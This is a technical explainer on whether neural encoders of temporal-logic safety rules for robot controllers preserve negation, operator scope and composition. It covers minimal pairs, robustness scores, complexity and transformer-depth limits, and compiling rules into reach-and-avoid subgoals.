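# Can learned embeddings of formal safety rules preserve negation, scope and composition?

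## Safety rules in temporal logic and what it means to preserve them

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing how a situation unfolds over time, for example that something never happens, that it eventually happens, or that one condition holds until another does. Engineers use it to specify and check software, and reinforcement learning researchers now use it to instruct robots and simulated agents. Some of the controllers for these agents take the rule as an input. An encoder, usually a neural network, turns the rule into a list of numbers called its embedding, and a policy picks actions from that embedding and the agent's observations. At run time the policy has no other access to the rule, so it cannot act on a distinction that the embedding leaves out.

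Let p stand for "the robot is in the red zone", where the red zone is a hazard. The rule "always not p", written G¬p, forbids ever being in the red zone. The rule "not always p", written ¬Gp, forbids only being there at every moment. The formulas use the same three symbols with two swapped. They are a minimal pair, meaning two rules that differ by one small change of form but have different meanings. Three sequences of moments show the difference, each continuing forever as its last entry suggests.

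| Trace | Moments | G¬p | ¬Gp |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hazard | clear, clear, clear, clear, … | true | true |
| One hazard | clear, hazard, clear, clear, … | false | true |
| Hazard at every step | hazard, hazard, hazard, hazard, … | false | false |

The two rules differ only on the trace with one hazard. G¬p is stricter, since every trace that satisfies it also satisfies ¬Gp, so confusing the rules is more dangerous in one direction than the other. A controller that receives G¬p but acts on ¬Gp will enter the red zone whenever that is convenient. The opposite mistake makes the robot more careful than necessary. Test runs in which the red zone is never on the robot's way would reveal neither mistake.

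### Operators and scope

The statement p is an atomic proposition: a basic statement that is true or false at each moment. A trace lists, moment by moment, which atomic propositions are true. The language of the two rules is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs. Its formulas combine atomic propositions with these operators, where φ and ψ stand for any formulas:

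| Operator | Meaning at a given moment |
|---|---|
| ¬φ | φ is false |
| φ ∧ ψ | φ and ψ are both true |
| φ ∨ ψ | at least one of φ and ψ is true |
| Gφ ("always") | φ is true now and at every later moment |
| Fφ ("eventually") | φ is true now or at some later moment |
| φ U ψ ("until") | ψ is true now or at some later moment, and φ is true at every moment before that |

Many authors write □ for G and ◇ for F. There is also a "next" operator, which matters little here.

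The operators are not independent of one another. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, take negation, "and", "next" and "until" as basic and define the rest. Fφ is then short for ⊤ U φ, where ⊤ is a statement that is always true. Unfolding their definition of G gives Gφ ≡ ¬F¬φ: φ always holds exactly when there is no moment at which it fails. Putting ¬p in place of φ yields

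G¬p ≡ ¬F¬¬p ≡ ¬Fp,

and negating both sides of Gp ≡ ¬F¬p yields

¬Gp ≡ ¬¬F¬p ≡ F¬p.

"Always not p" means "never p", while "not always p" means "at some point, not p". Moving a negation past G ("always") turns it into F ("eventually"), and vice versa, so the position of ¬ determines which operator effectively applies.

An operator's scope is the part of a formula it applies to. Let a mean "the arm is moving" and b mean "the guard door is open". Then ¬(a ∧ b) is false only when the arm is moving and the door is open, while (¬a) ∧ b is true only when the arm is still and the door is open. The two formulas disagree whenever the door is shut. With G in front, G¬(a ∧ b) is a sensible interlock, but G((¬a) ∧ b) requires the arm to stay still and the door to stay open at all times.

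Temporal operators also have scope. *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) instructs an agent in a small grid world with formulas such as F(red ∧ F green), which means "reach red and afterwards green". Moving one bracket gives F red ∧ F green, which accepts either order. *Distilling Formal Logic into Neural Spaces* (Candussio, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) points to a pair without brackets, in which only the order of the operators differs. GFφ means that φ keeps recurring forever, while FGφ means that from some moment on φ always holds.

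*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey of robot learning by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), gives the example of an office robot that must never visit the conference room while the room is busy. The survey prints this rule as "always busy implies not in the room", without brackets. The intended formula is G(busy → ¬room), but under the usual convention, a one-place operator such as G applies only to the shortest piece to its right, so the printed string means (G busy) → ¬room. That formula constrains only the present moment, and only if the room stays busy forever, so a robot that walks in on a meeting one step later does not violate it. A human reader supplies the brackets from the accompanying explanation, often without noticing, but an encoder that receives only the formula does not have that explanation.

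### What a finite stretch of behaviour can settle

LTL formulas are true or false of infinite traces, but anyone watching a robot has seen only finitely many steps. A safety property is one whose violations can always be detected in finitely many steps, because no continuation can undo them. Its opposite is a co-safety property, also called a guarantee property, whose satisfaction can always be detected in finitely many steps.

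G¬p is a safety property because a single moment in the red zone permanently violates it, while no finite period outside the zone can confirm it. ¬Gp is equivalent to F¬p, so it is a co-safety property, permanently satisfied by a single moment outside the red zone. On the one-hazard trace, ¬Gp is satisfied at the first moment, and G¬p is violated at the second, when the hazard arrives.

Zhu, Tabajara and colleagues (2017) state in *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* that a formula φ is a safety formula exactly when ¬φ is a co-safety formula, and each finite stretch that refutes φ confirms ¬φ. Gp is a safety formula, so ¬Gp is a co-safety formula, while G¬p is still a safety formula. They also give a check based on the formula's shape. If no "until" (F counts as one) remains after every negation is pushed inwards to an atomic proposition, the formula is a safety formula. G¬p passes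 this check, but ¬Gp becomes F¬p and fails. The check can miss safety formulas written in an awkward form. Deciding whether an arbitrary LTL formula is a safety formula is PSPACE-complete, and the known methods can take time exponential in the formula's length.

Many useful rules belong to neither class. Amjad and colleagues give the example G(request → F answer), "every request eventually gets an answer". After any finite record, a pending request may still be answered and a new request may still go unanswered, so the record can't establish that the rule is satisfied or that it is violated.

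### Robustness: by how much a rule holds

A robot that passes the red zone at two metres and one that passes at two centimetres both satisfy G¬p. Signal temporal logic (STL) makes room for that difference. Its atomic propositions are comparisons on real-valued signals, such as "speed is at least 3", and its temporal operators carry time bounds, so that G with the subscript [0,10] means "at every moment of the next ten seconds". Besides true and false, STL gives each formula a robustness: a number saying by how much a trajectory satisfies the formula (positive) or violates it (negative). At exactly zero the sign leaves the question open. Candussio and colleagues list the clauses, writing ρ for robustness:

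- for a comparison x ≥ θ, ρ is x − θ;
- for ¬φ, ρ is −ρ(φ), a flip of sign;
- for φ ∧ ψ, ρ is the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ), and for φ ∨ ψ the larger;
- for Gφ, ρ is the minimum of ρ(φ) over the time window, and for Fφ the maximum.

The clauses for G and F have the same form as those for "and" and "or", because temporal operators act as conjunctions and disjunctions along the time axis (*Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification*, 2017). "Until" combines the two. In the version used in *Logic-based Resilience Computation of Power Systems Against Frequency Requirements* (2025), the score for each candidate moment is the minimum of ψ's robustness at that moment and φ's robustness at all earlier moments. The formula's robustness is the highest of these scores.

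Suppose now that p means "the robot is less than one metre from the machine". If x is the clearance in metres, ¬p has robustness x − 1. Four measurements for each of the earlier traces give the following.

| Trace | Clearance | Robustness of ¬p | G¬p (minimum) | ¬Gp ≡ F¬p (maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hazard | 3, 2, 4, 3 | 2, 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 3 |
| One hazard | 3, 0.5, 2, 3 | 2, −0.5, 1, 2 | −0.5 | 2 |
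| Hazard at every step | 0.5, 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 | −0.5, −0.8, −0.2, −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.2 |

The signs of the robustness values match the table of truth values. The one-hazard trajectory violates G¬p by half a metre but satisfies ¬Gp by two metres, so a controller that maximises the robustness of ¬Gp instead of G¬p would score this run as a clear success. Taking the minimum also discards information, because G¬p scores −0.5 here whether the robot came too close once or came equally close a hundred times.

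### From rule to action

A rule-conditioned controller is a single policy that receives a rule's embedding as input and is meant to obey whichever rule it is given. *LTL2Action* shows the basic design. Suppose the instruction is F(red ∧ F green) ∧ G¬blue, which means go to red, then to green, and never touch blue. At each step, a labelling function, in practice a set of event detectors, determines which atomic propositions are true in the current state. A program then rewrites the formula to cover only what remains. Once the agent touches red, the formula becomes F green ∧ G¬blue. An encoder turns this formula into a vector, a second network processes the agent's observations, and a policy network takes both outputs and emits an action. During training, the agent receives a reward of 1 when the formula becomes definitely true, −1 when it becomes definitely false and 0 otherwise, and the episode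 ends at the first non-zero reward.

Under this scheme, the two formulas in the minimal pair give the agent opposite training signals. With G¬p as the whole instruction, the agent receives −1 at the first hazard and 0 for as long as it stays clear, so it can never earn a positive reward. With ¬Gp, it is never penalised and receives 1 at the first clear moment, after which its actions no longer affect the reward. If the encoder gives both formulas the same vector, the policy network has to produce the same behaviour for both, and training will settle on a compromise that depends on how often each formula came up.

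Vaezipoor and colleagues assume that the labelling function makes no errors. Whether this holds does not depend on the encoder. Even with a perfect embedding of G¬blue, a robot can break the rule if its detector mistakes blue for grey.

Training a separate policy for each rule would avoid the need for an encoder. Most existing methods do learn one fixed specification, according to *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026), a set of test environments for LTL-following agents. It attributes the growing interest in generalisation partly to task requirements that change after training. There are also too many possible rules to train a policy for each, or even to train one policy on all of them. In *LTL2Action*, one family of tasks, sequences of places to reach with other places to avoid on the way, has over 970 million members, and another has more than 5 × 10³⁹. The aim is therefore a "single,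 universal policy" (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026, *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*) that can follow rules it has not seen in training. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) pursues the same aim.

*Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Lauffer and colleagues, 2025) represents each rule as an automaton, a finite machine that tracks whether the rule is satisfied, violated or still open. A policy that is an ordinary feed-forward network cannot take an automaton as input, so an encoder must first turn it into a vector. Whether the policy can be optimal then depends on the encoder. Manganaris and colleagues write in their survey that methods of this kind give up the formal soundness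 of their specifications in exchange for versatility. For STL, *TeLoGraF* (2025), which trains a planner on more than 200,000 specifications, lists the lack of any analysis of what makes a good encoder as one of three obstacles in the field.

### Separation, invariance and compositionality

"Preserving" a rule can mean several things, and an encoder can do one without doing another. The meaning of a formula φ is the set of traces that satisfy it, written ⟦φ⟧, and its embedding is written e(φ).

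Separation requires that rules with different meanings receive different embeddings: if ⟦φ⟧ ≠ ⟦ψ⟧, then e(φ) ≠ e(ψ). This can easily fail when an embedding is built from a sample of models. *Vector space embeddings of modal logic formulas* (Casavecchia, Paparella and Serrentino, 2026) works in modal logic, the broader family to which temporal logic belongs, and represents a formula by a row of ones and zeros recording which models in a sample satisfy it. Applied to the three traces at the start of this section, this method gives (1, 0, 0) for G¬p and (1, 1, 0) for ¬Gp. Without the one-hazard trace, both become (1, 0). The paper acknowledges that a model outside the sample may satisfy one formula but not the other, and its procedure for choosing models removes duplicate models without ensuring that inequivalent formulas get different vectors. Its similarity score divides the number of models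 that satisfy both formulas by the smaller of the two formulas' own counts. Even with all three traces, G¬p and ¬Gp get a perfect score of 1/1, because every trace that satisfies G¬p also satisfies ¬Gp. A component that used only this score could not distinguish the pair from two identical vectors.

Strict inequality is a weak requirement for a network that works with real numbers. Two vectors that differ only in the ninth decimal place count as separate by the definition, but a policy network will almost certainly produce the same actions for both. A controller needs a gap wide enough to change its actions. This need conflicts with a popular design goal, which *Towards Invertible Semantic-Preserving Embeddings of Logical Formulae* (2023) calls semantic consistency, that formulas with similar meanings should receive nearby vectors. If "similar" means "agree on most trajectories", and 98 of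 every 100 sampled trajectories never touch the red zone, then G¬p and ¬Gp agree at least 98 per cent of the time and should receive nearby vectors.

Invariance, the converse of separation, requires that e(φ) = e(ψ) whenever ⟦φ⟧ = ⟦ψ⟧. For example, G¬p and ¬Fp are equivalent, so a controller should drive the same way whichever one it is given. Candussio and colleagues measured how close a trained STL encoder comes to invariance. On about 3,000 pairs of logically equivalent formulas, the embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.966, where exact invariance would give 1. Formulas that looked alike but differed in meaning scored 0.308. The encoder is therefore only approximately invariant, and the harm depends on how sharply the policy responds to the remaining difference.

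Compositionality requires that the embedding of a compound rule can be computed from the embeddings of its parts and the operator that joins them. There must be a function N with e(¬φ) = N(e(φ)) for every φ, a function C with e(φ ∧ ψ) = C(e(φ), e(ψ)), and likewise for the other operators. This can fail even without a neural network. Suppose the "embedding" of a rule is the verdict a monitor can give on the evidence so far, which is true, false or undecided. Before anything has happened, Fa and F¬a are both undecided, but Fa ∨ F¬a is already true, since a will either hold or not at the first moment. For unrelated propositions b and c, Fb and F¬c are also undecided, and so is Fb ∨ F¬c. A function for ∨ would therefore have to map the same pair of inputs, "undecided" and "undecided", to "true" in one case and "undecided" in the other, which is impossible. The failure comes from the three-valued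 verdict, which keeps too little information about each formula, and not from the logic itself. Amjad and colleagues restore compositionality by storing the set of traces, finite and infinite, that definitely confirm each formula and the set that definitely refute it.

An encoder with exact separation and exact invariance is compositional. Separation means that e(φ) determines the meaning of φ, which determines the meaning of ¬φ. Invariance means that the meaning of ¬φ determines e(¬φ). So there is a function N that maps e(φ) to e(¬φ), and the same argument covers the other operators. The argument does not establish whether N is simple, or whether a network trained on some combinations of operators will compute it correctly on others, which is the problem of systematicity.

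The converse does not hold. An encoder that maps every rule to the same vector is invariant and compositional, but a controller could not use that vector to tell which rule to follow. An encoder that stores the formula's text separates all rules and composes them by joining strings, but it is not invariant, because it represents the equivalent formulas G¬p and ¬Fp differently. Failing at separation leads more directly to a robot entering the red zone than failing at either of the other two requirements, because once two rules share a vector, further training of the policy cannot make it obey both.

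## Limits on any fixed-size encoder of logical formulas

Better training can fix some failures of separation and invariance. Other failures result from limits on the vector's size, the encoder's running time or its number of layers, and no change in training data can remove them. Negation is also difficult to learn. Networks that handle long chains of negation correctly exist in theory, but training almost never produces them.

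### Room in the vector

Without temporal operators, the meaning of a formula over n atomic propositions is its truth table, which gives its truth value for each of the 2^n combinations of true and false. Every possible truth table belongs to some formula, so there are 2^(2^n) formulas of which no two are equivalent. An embedding with d coordinates of b bits each has only 2^(db) possible values, so separating all these formulas requires db to be at least 2^n.

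| Propositions | Bits needed | Coordinates of 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 2 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 64 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 65,536 |

An embedding with 64 coordinates of 16 bits each has exactly enough possible vectors to give every inequivalent propositional formula over ten propositions its own. With eleven propositions, some inequivalent formulas must share a vector, and with twenty, nearly all of them do.

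In linear temporal logic (LTL), even a single proposition yields infinitely many inequivalent formulas. F(p ∧ F¬p) is true when p holds at some point and fails later, F(p ∧ F(¬p ∧ Fp)) also requires p to hold again after that, and each further alternation gives a formula with a new meaning. A vector of fixed size and finite precision has only finitely many possible values, so it cannot separate all these formulas.

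Almost none of these formulas is a rule that anyone would write, because nearly all of them are too long. An alphabet of 32 symbols is enough for twenty propositions, the operators and the brackets, and each symbol then takes five bits. Fewer than 2^1,000,001 formulas have 200,000 symbols or fewer, so nearly all of the 2^1,048,576 meanings need a longer formula.

There are 16^40 = 2^160 strings of 40 symbols from an alphabet of 16, so 160 bits, or ten 16-bit coordinates, can give every rule of that length its own code. A policy could hardly distinguish neighbouring codes at that density, but 80 coordinates are enough even if it can reliably distinguish only four levels (two bits) per coordinate. Capacity therefore limits separation only when rules can be arbitrarily long, and it does not explain why an encoder with a few hundred coordinates would confuse G¬p with ¬Gp.

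### The time needed to recognise equivalent rules

Suppose that an encoder e runs in polynomial time and has exact separation and exact invariance on all propositional formulas. (Its vector may grow with the formula, since a fixed one would fail by the counting argument.) Then the following procedure decides whether any two formulas φ and ψ are equivalent:

1. Compute e(φ) and e(ψ).
2. Compare the two vectors coordinate by coordinate.
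3. If they match, answer "equivalent", which is correct by separation.
4. If they differ, answer "not equivalent", which is correct by invariance.

Every step takes polynomial time. Let ψ be p ∧ ¬p, which is never true. A formula φ is equivalent to ψ exactly when no combination of truth values makes φ true, so the procedure would also solve satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem. P would then equal NP, meaning that a computer could solve in polynomial time every problem whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Equivalence is coNP-complete because a single combination on which two formulas disagree proves that they are not equivalent, and every other problem with such short disproofs reduces to equivalence.

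The consequence would be stronger for LTL. Prasad Sistla and Edmund Clarke proved in 1985 that LTL satisfiability is PSPACE-complete, and equivalence has the same complexity. An exact polynomial-time encoder for LTL would therefore let us solve every problem solvable with polynomial memory in polynomial time.

Both conclusions rest on separations that nobody has proved. P versus NP was still open on 3 December, according to Lance Fortnow's post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. The November proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart, does not settle it. A stronger assumption, the exponential-time hypothesis, turned out to be false. It held that satisfiability takes time exponential in the number of variables n, even for formulas built from three-part clauses. Computational Complexity reported in October that OpenAI had found an algorithm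 whose exponent is of order n log log n/√(log n), which grows more slowly than n. Since a formula of length m translates into such clauses with a number of variables proportional to m, nobody can now argue that an exact propositional encoder must take time exponential in the length of the rule. The argument against a polynomial-time encoder stands, but an unconditional proof is far off. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2026) puts the strongest known lower bound for a function in P at about 3.5n gates, while separating P from NP through circuits would require a lower bound for satisfiability that grows faster than every polynomial.

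Random sampling does not overcome these limits for Boolean formulas, although it works well for polynomials. Chukhin and colleagues explain that one can test whether two arithmetic formulas compute the same polynomial by evaluating their difference at a random point from a large enough set, because a non-zero polynomial is unlikely to vanish there. A polynomial's values at a few such points would therefore make a nearly exact embedding that takes little compute. Two Boolean formulas, however, can differ on very few inputs. The conjunction of twenty propositions differs from "false" on only one of 1,048,576 combinations of truth values, and a random sample of a thousand combinations will almost always miss it.

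This limit applies only to separation and invariance together, since either is easy to achieve alone. Formulas without temporal operators escape the limit if they are restricted to a few propositions. With ten propositions, an encoder can evaluate the formula on all 1,024 combinations and use the list of answers as the embedding. This embedding has exact separation and exact invariance, and is therefore compositional. Negation flips every bit, and "and" takes the smaller of each pair of bits. LTL rules also need a cap on length, because even one proposition yields infinitely many meanings. Alternatively, a designer can compile the rule into a minimal automaton before the robot starts, which is exact but may take exponential time or longer, or accept approximate invariance, as Candussio and colleagues do with their trained STL encoder.

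### Negation as a parity problem

Negation is hard to encode even in short formulas, because one symbol can reverse the meaning of everything in its scope. For example, pushing the negations inwards in ¬F¬G¬p gives GG¬p, which is equivalent to G¬p, "never enter the red zone". Deleting the second ¬ from the original formula gives ¬FG¬p, which is equivalent to GFp, "keep going back to the red zone". An operator's effective meaning depends on whether the number of negations above it is even or odd. An encoder that reads the formula as written has to track that count, and the general form of the task is PARITY, which is deciding whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones.

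Many text encoders are transformers, networks that pass a sequence of symbols through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every position takes a weighted average over the others, a step called attention. Michael Hahn proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) that, under two formal models of attention, no transformer computes PARITY at all input lengths. In ordinary attention with bounded weights, one symbol among n contributes about 1/n to an average, so flipping it moves the output by an amount that shrinks as the formula grows, while PARITY requires the output to change completely. Recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and update a memory, do not have this problem because one bit of memory is enough to compute PARITY.

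Layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales each vector, can get around the averaging argument by magnifying the tiny difference. David Chiang and Peter Cholak used it in 2022 to construct a transformer that computes PARITY. Such constructions need numbers whose precision grows with the input. At constant precision, *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) places transformers of fixed depth inside AC⁰, the class of problems that circuits with "and", "or" and "not" gates can solve with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many gates. A theorem from the 1980s shows that PARITY lies outside AC⁰, so the proof that these transformers cannot compute it doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture. If precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, the upper bound becomes TC⁰, which also allows gates that take a majority vote, and TC⁰ contains PARITY.

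Chiang and Cholak also found that training did not arrive at their solution. Hahn and Rofin (2024) explain why in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* They use average sensitivity, which is the expected number of bits in a random input that would each change the answer if flipped alone. For n-bit inputs, it is n for PARITY, about √n for MAJORITY (are more than half the bits ones?) and 1 for a function that looks only at the first bit. They then change all the weights of a trained transformer by a small random amount and measure the mean squared change in its outputs, with answers coded as +1 and −1. For long inputs, this is at least the average sensitivity divided by n, minus a term that shrinks exponentially with the network's width, however small the change in weights. For PARITY the bound is close to 1, the same change one would get by replacing every answer with 0, halfway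 between yes and no. For MAJORITY the bound falls towards 0 and becomes uninformative. A transformer that computes PARITY on long inputs is therefore isolated among networks that compute something else, and training is unlikely to find it.

Experiments support the sensitivity theory, at least on PARITY. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained four-layer transformers on inputs of 8 to 256 symbols with up to 65,536 examples. As inputs grew, the networks failed to fit even their training data. Large language models also failed the task with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The theory was less reliable as a general guide. It matched the training results on six of the nine tasks it covers. The networks failed to learn the other three, although the theory did not predict that they would be hard.

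Safety rules are short and contain few negations, so a theorem about long random bit strings does not show that an encoder of 40-symbol rules must fail. Transformers learn parity well when it involves only a few fixed positions. But the positions of negations vary from rule to rule, and Altabaa and colleagues found that the same networks failed when the input specified which positions to use. The networks also failed when they had to compute a plain "all" or "any" over those positions instead of parity, so locating the relevant symbols is probably a large part of the difficulty.

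A fixed-size encoder may fail to separate minimal pairs that differ by one negation, or to give φ and ¬¬φ the same embedding. Rewriting the rule before encoding it avoids most of this problem. A simple program can push every negation inwards until it stands directly before a proposition, swapping G with F and "and" with "or", and replacing "until" with its partner operator, usually called "release". The result is at most modestly longer than the original. No chains of negations remain, and the two rules at the start of this discussion become GG¬p and GFp, which differ in a visible operator. Rules that use "if and only if" are an exception, because each "if and only if" contains a small parity problem, and expanding it copies both sides.

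### Nesting and the number of layers

Rewriting does not flatten the rule, though, and an encoder with exact separation and invariance has to resolve all of its nesting. Replacing each proposition in a formula with ⊤ (always true) or ⊥ (always false), as in ¬(⊤ ∧ (⊥ ∨ ¬⊤)), makes the whole formula equivalent to ⊤ or to ⊥. Invariance gives all formulas equivalent to ⊤ one embedding and all those equivalent to ⊥ another, and separation ensures that the two embeddings differ, so computing the embedding amounts to evaluating the formula. An ordinary program can do this in one pass by storing unfinished brackets, but a transformer has only a fixed number of layers.

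*Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025) gives a conditional impossibility result for tree-structured questions, which can encode Boolean formulas. Evaluating Boolean formulas is complete for NC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows at most logarithmically with input length. Fixed-depth transformers with logarithmic precision can solve only problems in TC⁰. If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, then for any fixed number of layers and any polynomial parameter budget, there is a question size at which no such transformer can answer every question correctly. At constant precision, the result holds without assuming TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, because formulas can express PARITY, which these transformers cannot compute.

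*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (November 2026) calls TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ the standard conjecture, but it is still unproved. A proof looks distant. Computational Complexity (2025) noted that, as of October 2025, nobody could show that nondeterministic exponential time, a class vastly larger than NC¹, lies outside the version of TC⁰ that allows a separately designed circuit for each input length.

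This result does not apply to formulas with bounded nesting depth. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) constructs a transformer that evaluates a circuit level by level, using two layers for each, so 12 layers handle six levels of "and", "or" and "not". The construction does not show that training would find it. Most interlocks are shallow, but a formula for visiting places in order, such as F(a ∧ F(b ∧ Fc)), gets two levels deeper with each added place. Graph networks that pass messages along the syntax tree are similarly limited by their number of rounds, since information moves one level per round.

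Adding a policy network after the encoder does not provide the missing depth. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove that any pipeline with a constant number of passes through fixed-depth networks is a circuit of fixed depth. They also trained small transformers to multiply long sequences of permutations, a problem with the same complexity as formula evaluation. Networks that wrote out the running product solved every length from 8 to 128, but their accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters erased it. Networks without this written working succeeded only on short inputs, and the length at which they failed grew with the number of layers. Testing an encoder only on rules no deeper than those in training could therefore miss the failure entirely. However, *Learning to Read Events* cautions that an asymptotic bound does not establish why a model got a particular finite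 input wrong.

Chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps, is the other way to overcome this limit, if there are enough steps. With a number of steps proportional to log n, the model stays inside TC⁰, and *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) gives a short proof. With so few steps, there are only polynomially many possible transcripts, and a fixed-depth circuit can check them all in parallel and accept if a valid one leads to "yes". A number of steps proportional to n is enough to evaluate a formula, because a transformer can simulate a Turing machine with about one written step per machine step. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) build on this result in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* and prove that raising the number of allowed steps from r(n) to r(n)^(1+ε), for any ε above zero, always makes more problems solvable.

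An encoder that reasoned in written steps could keep invariance and separation on deeply nested formulas of constants, but would still not recognise all equivalent rules. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) explains that a transformer with polynomially many written steps is still a polynomial-time algorithm. The equivalence argument therefore still applies to it.

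## Compiling the rule into subgoals before the network sees it

A network given a rule as written has to determine what each negation and bracket applies to. An ordinary program can do this exactly, and several recent controllers run one first. They then give the network a simpler input, usually a list of situations to reach and situations to avoid.

### Moving negations down to the propositions

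The simplest of these programs puts the formula into negation normal form, where ¬ stands only directly before atomic propositions. For ¬G(a ∨ b), "not always a or b", this takes two steps:

1. Since ¬Gφ ≡ F¬φ, the formula becomes F¬(a ∨ b).
2. Since ¬(φ ∨ ψ) ≡ ¬φ ∧ ¬ψ, it then becomes F(¬a ∧ ¬b).

The result means "at some moment, neither a nor b". If the negation had started inside the G, as in G¬(a ∨ b), the result would have been G(¬a ∧ ¬b), which means "at every moment, neither a nor b".

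Negating "until" is less tidy, since the negation of "avoid a until b", ¬(¬a U b), becomes (¬b U (a ∧ ¬b)) ∨ G¬b. This means that either a happens strictly before any b, or b never happens. The formula avoids the "release" operator but contains b three times.

An encoder that reads the normal form never has to count negations, but it still has to learn the rest of the language, including how F and G differ, what each "until" covers and how nested operators combine. The program leaves F(a ∧ Fb) and Fa ∧ Fb unchanged because neither contains a negation.

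### Rewriting the rule after each event

LTL progression is the procedure that turns F(red ∧ F green) into F green once the agent has touched red. Vaezipoor and colleagues define it clause by clause. Write prog(φ) for what remains of φ after the current moment:

- prog(p) is "true" if p holds now and "false" if it does not;
- prog(¬φ) is ¬prog(φ), and prog(φ ∧ ψ) is prog(φ) ∧ prog(ψ);
- prog(φ U ψ) is prog(ψ) ∨ (prog(φ) ∧ (φ U ψ)).

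By the last clause, either ψ is dealt with now, or φ is dealt with now and the whole "until" carries over to the next moment. It follows that prog(Fφ) is prog(φ) ∨ Fφ and prog(Gφ) is prog(φ) ∧ Gφ. On "always not p" and "not always p", where p is being in the red zone, the clauses give:

| Current moment | G¬p becomes | ¬Gp becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | ¬false ∧ G¬p, which is G¬p | ¬(false ∧ Gp), which is true |
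| Hazard | ¬true ∧ G¬p, which is false | ¬(true ∧ Gp), which is ¬Gp |

Progression removes the need for memory. Vaezipoor and colleagues prove that the best policy that sees only the current state and the remaining formula achieves the same expected reward as the best policy that sees the whole history. But the network still has to read the remaining formula. For example, ¬Gp is unchanged after a hazard, so the network still has to process a negation outside the G. Jackermeier and colleagues consider this the main drawback of the design, because the policy has to learn what the temporal operators mean from reward alone.

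### From formula to automaton

Progression can also run in advance, on every event that might happen. For example, the rule "avoid a until b, then eventually c" is written ¬a U (b ∧ Fc). Its three propositions have eight possible truth assignments, each of which is the set of propositions that are true at one moment, so {a, b} means that a and b are true and c is false. The program progresses the formula through all eight, makes each new result a state, and repeats the process on the new states until no more appear.

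| State | What remains | Current moment | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ¬a U (b ∧ Fc) | neither a nor b | Start |
| Start | | a without b | Failed |
| Start | | b without c | Middle |
| Start | | b and c together | Done |
| Middle | Fc | no c | Middle |
| Middle | | c | Done |

The "Done" and "Failed" states are permanent. The move to "Middle" requires simplifying a formula. On the assignment {b}, progression yields Fc ∨ (¬a U (b ∧ Fc)). The second half implies the first, so the formula is equivalent to Fc, but a program that doesn't simplify it will create an extra state. The table also shows that the rule is not broken if a and b become true at the same moment, which is easy to miss in the English, because "until" forbids a only before b.

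For rules about infinite traces, a Büchi automaton marks some states as accepting and accepts a trace if the run visits accepting states infinitely often. The "done" state is an accepting state that loops forever. The rule FG green means "from some moment on, always green", and no finite record can show that this moment has come. The automata in these controllers therefore include a jump that consumes no input and commits the agent to staying in green from then on. The jump becomes an extra action, and the network has to learn when to take it.

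The subgoals can now be read off a path to an accepting state. At each state on the path, the assignments that lead to the next state form the reach set, and assignments that lead elsewhere are candidates for the avoid set. Assignments that leave the state unchanged belong to neither. Suppose that a, b and c are coloured zones that never overlap. The path Start, Middle, Done then gives two steps:

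1. Reach b while avoiding a.
2. Reach c, with nothing to avoid.

The same procedure distinguishes the minimal pair G¬p and ¬Gp. G¬p compiles to "reach a moment without p, avoid p", repeated forever. ¬Gp compiles to "reach a moment without p, avoid nothing", after which anything is allowed. In the first step the reach sets are identical, so only the avoid sets distinguish the prohibition from the rule that one safe moment satisfies.

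### Sets of truth assignments

*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) builds a controller on these sequences. A depth-first search lists every path from the automaton's current state to a cycle containing an accepting state, and each path becomes a sequence of reach and avoid sets. The network encodes each set by summing the learned vectors of its truth assignments and transforming the result, then concatenates the reach and avoid vectors for each step. A recurrent network processes the steps from last to first, so the most urgent step has the most influence. A learned value function estimates the agent's chance of completing each sequence from its current position, and the policy follows the most promising one until the automaton changes state.

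The agent trains on random reach-avoid sequences instead of formulas, so the network never encounters ¬, G or U. The agent earns 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for meeting an assignment in the current avoid set. The network has to learn which half of the joined vector means "reach" and which means "avoid", which situations match each assignment, and how to move. Every training sequence with an avoid set gives practice in telling "reach" from "avoid", whereas an encoder that reads whole formulas has to learn negation in every position where it can occur.

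The network does not have to represent "forever" either. The program cuts an infinite sequence short after a fixed number of loops, so for G¬p the network receives only a few repetitions of "stay clear". The automaton stays in the same state as long as the robot obeys, so the program keeps presenting the same instruction. But the value function estimates only the chance of completing the repetitions in its input, so it is a poor guide to whether the robot can stay clear indefinitely.

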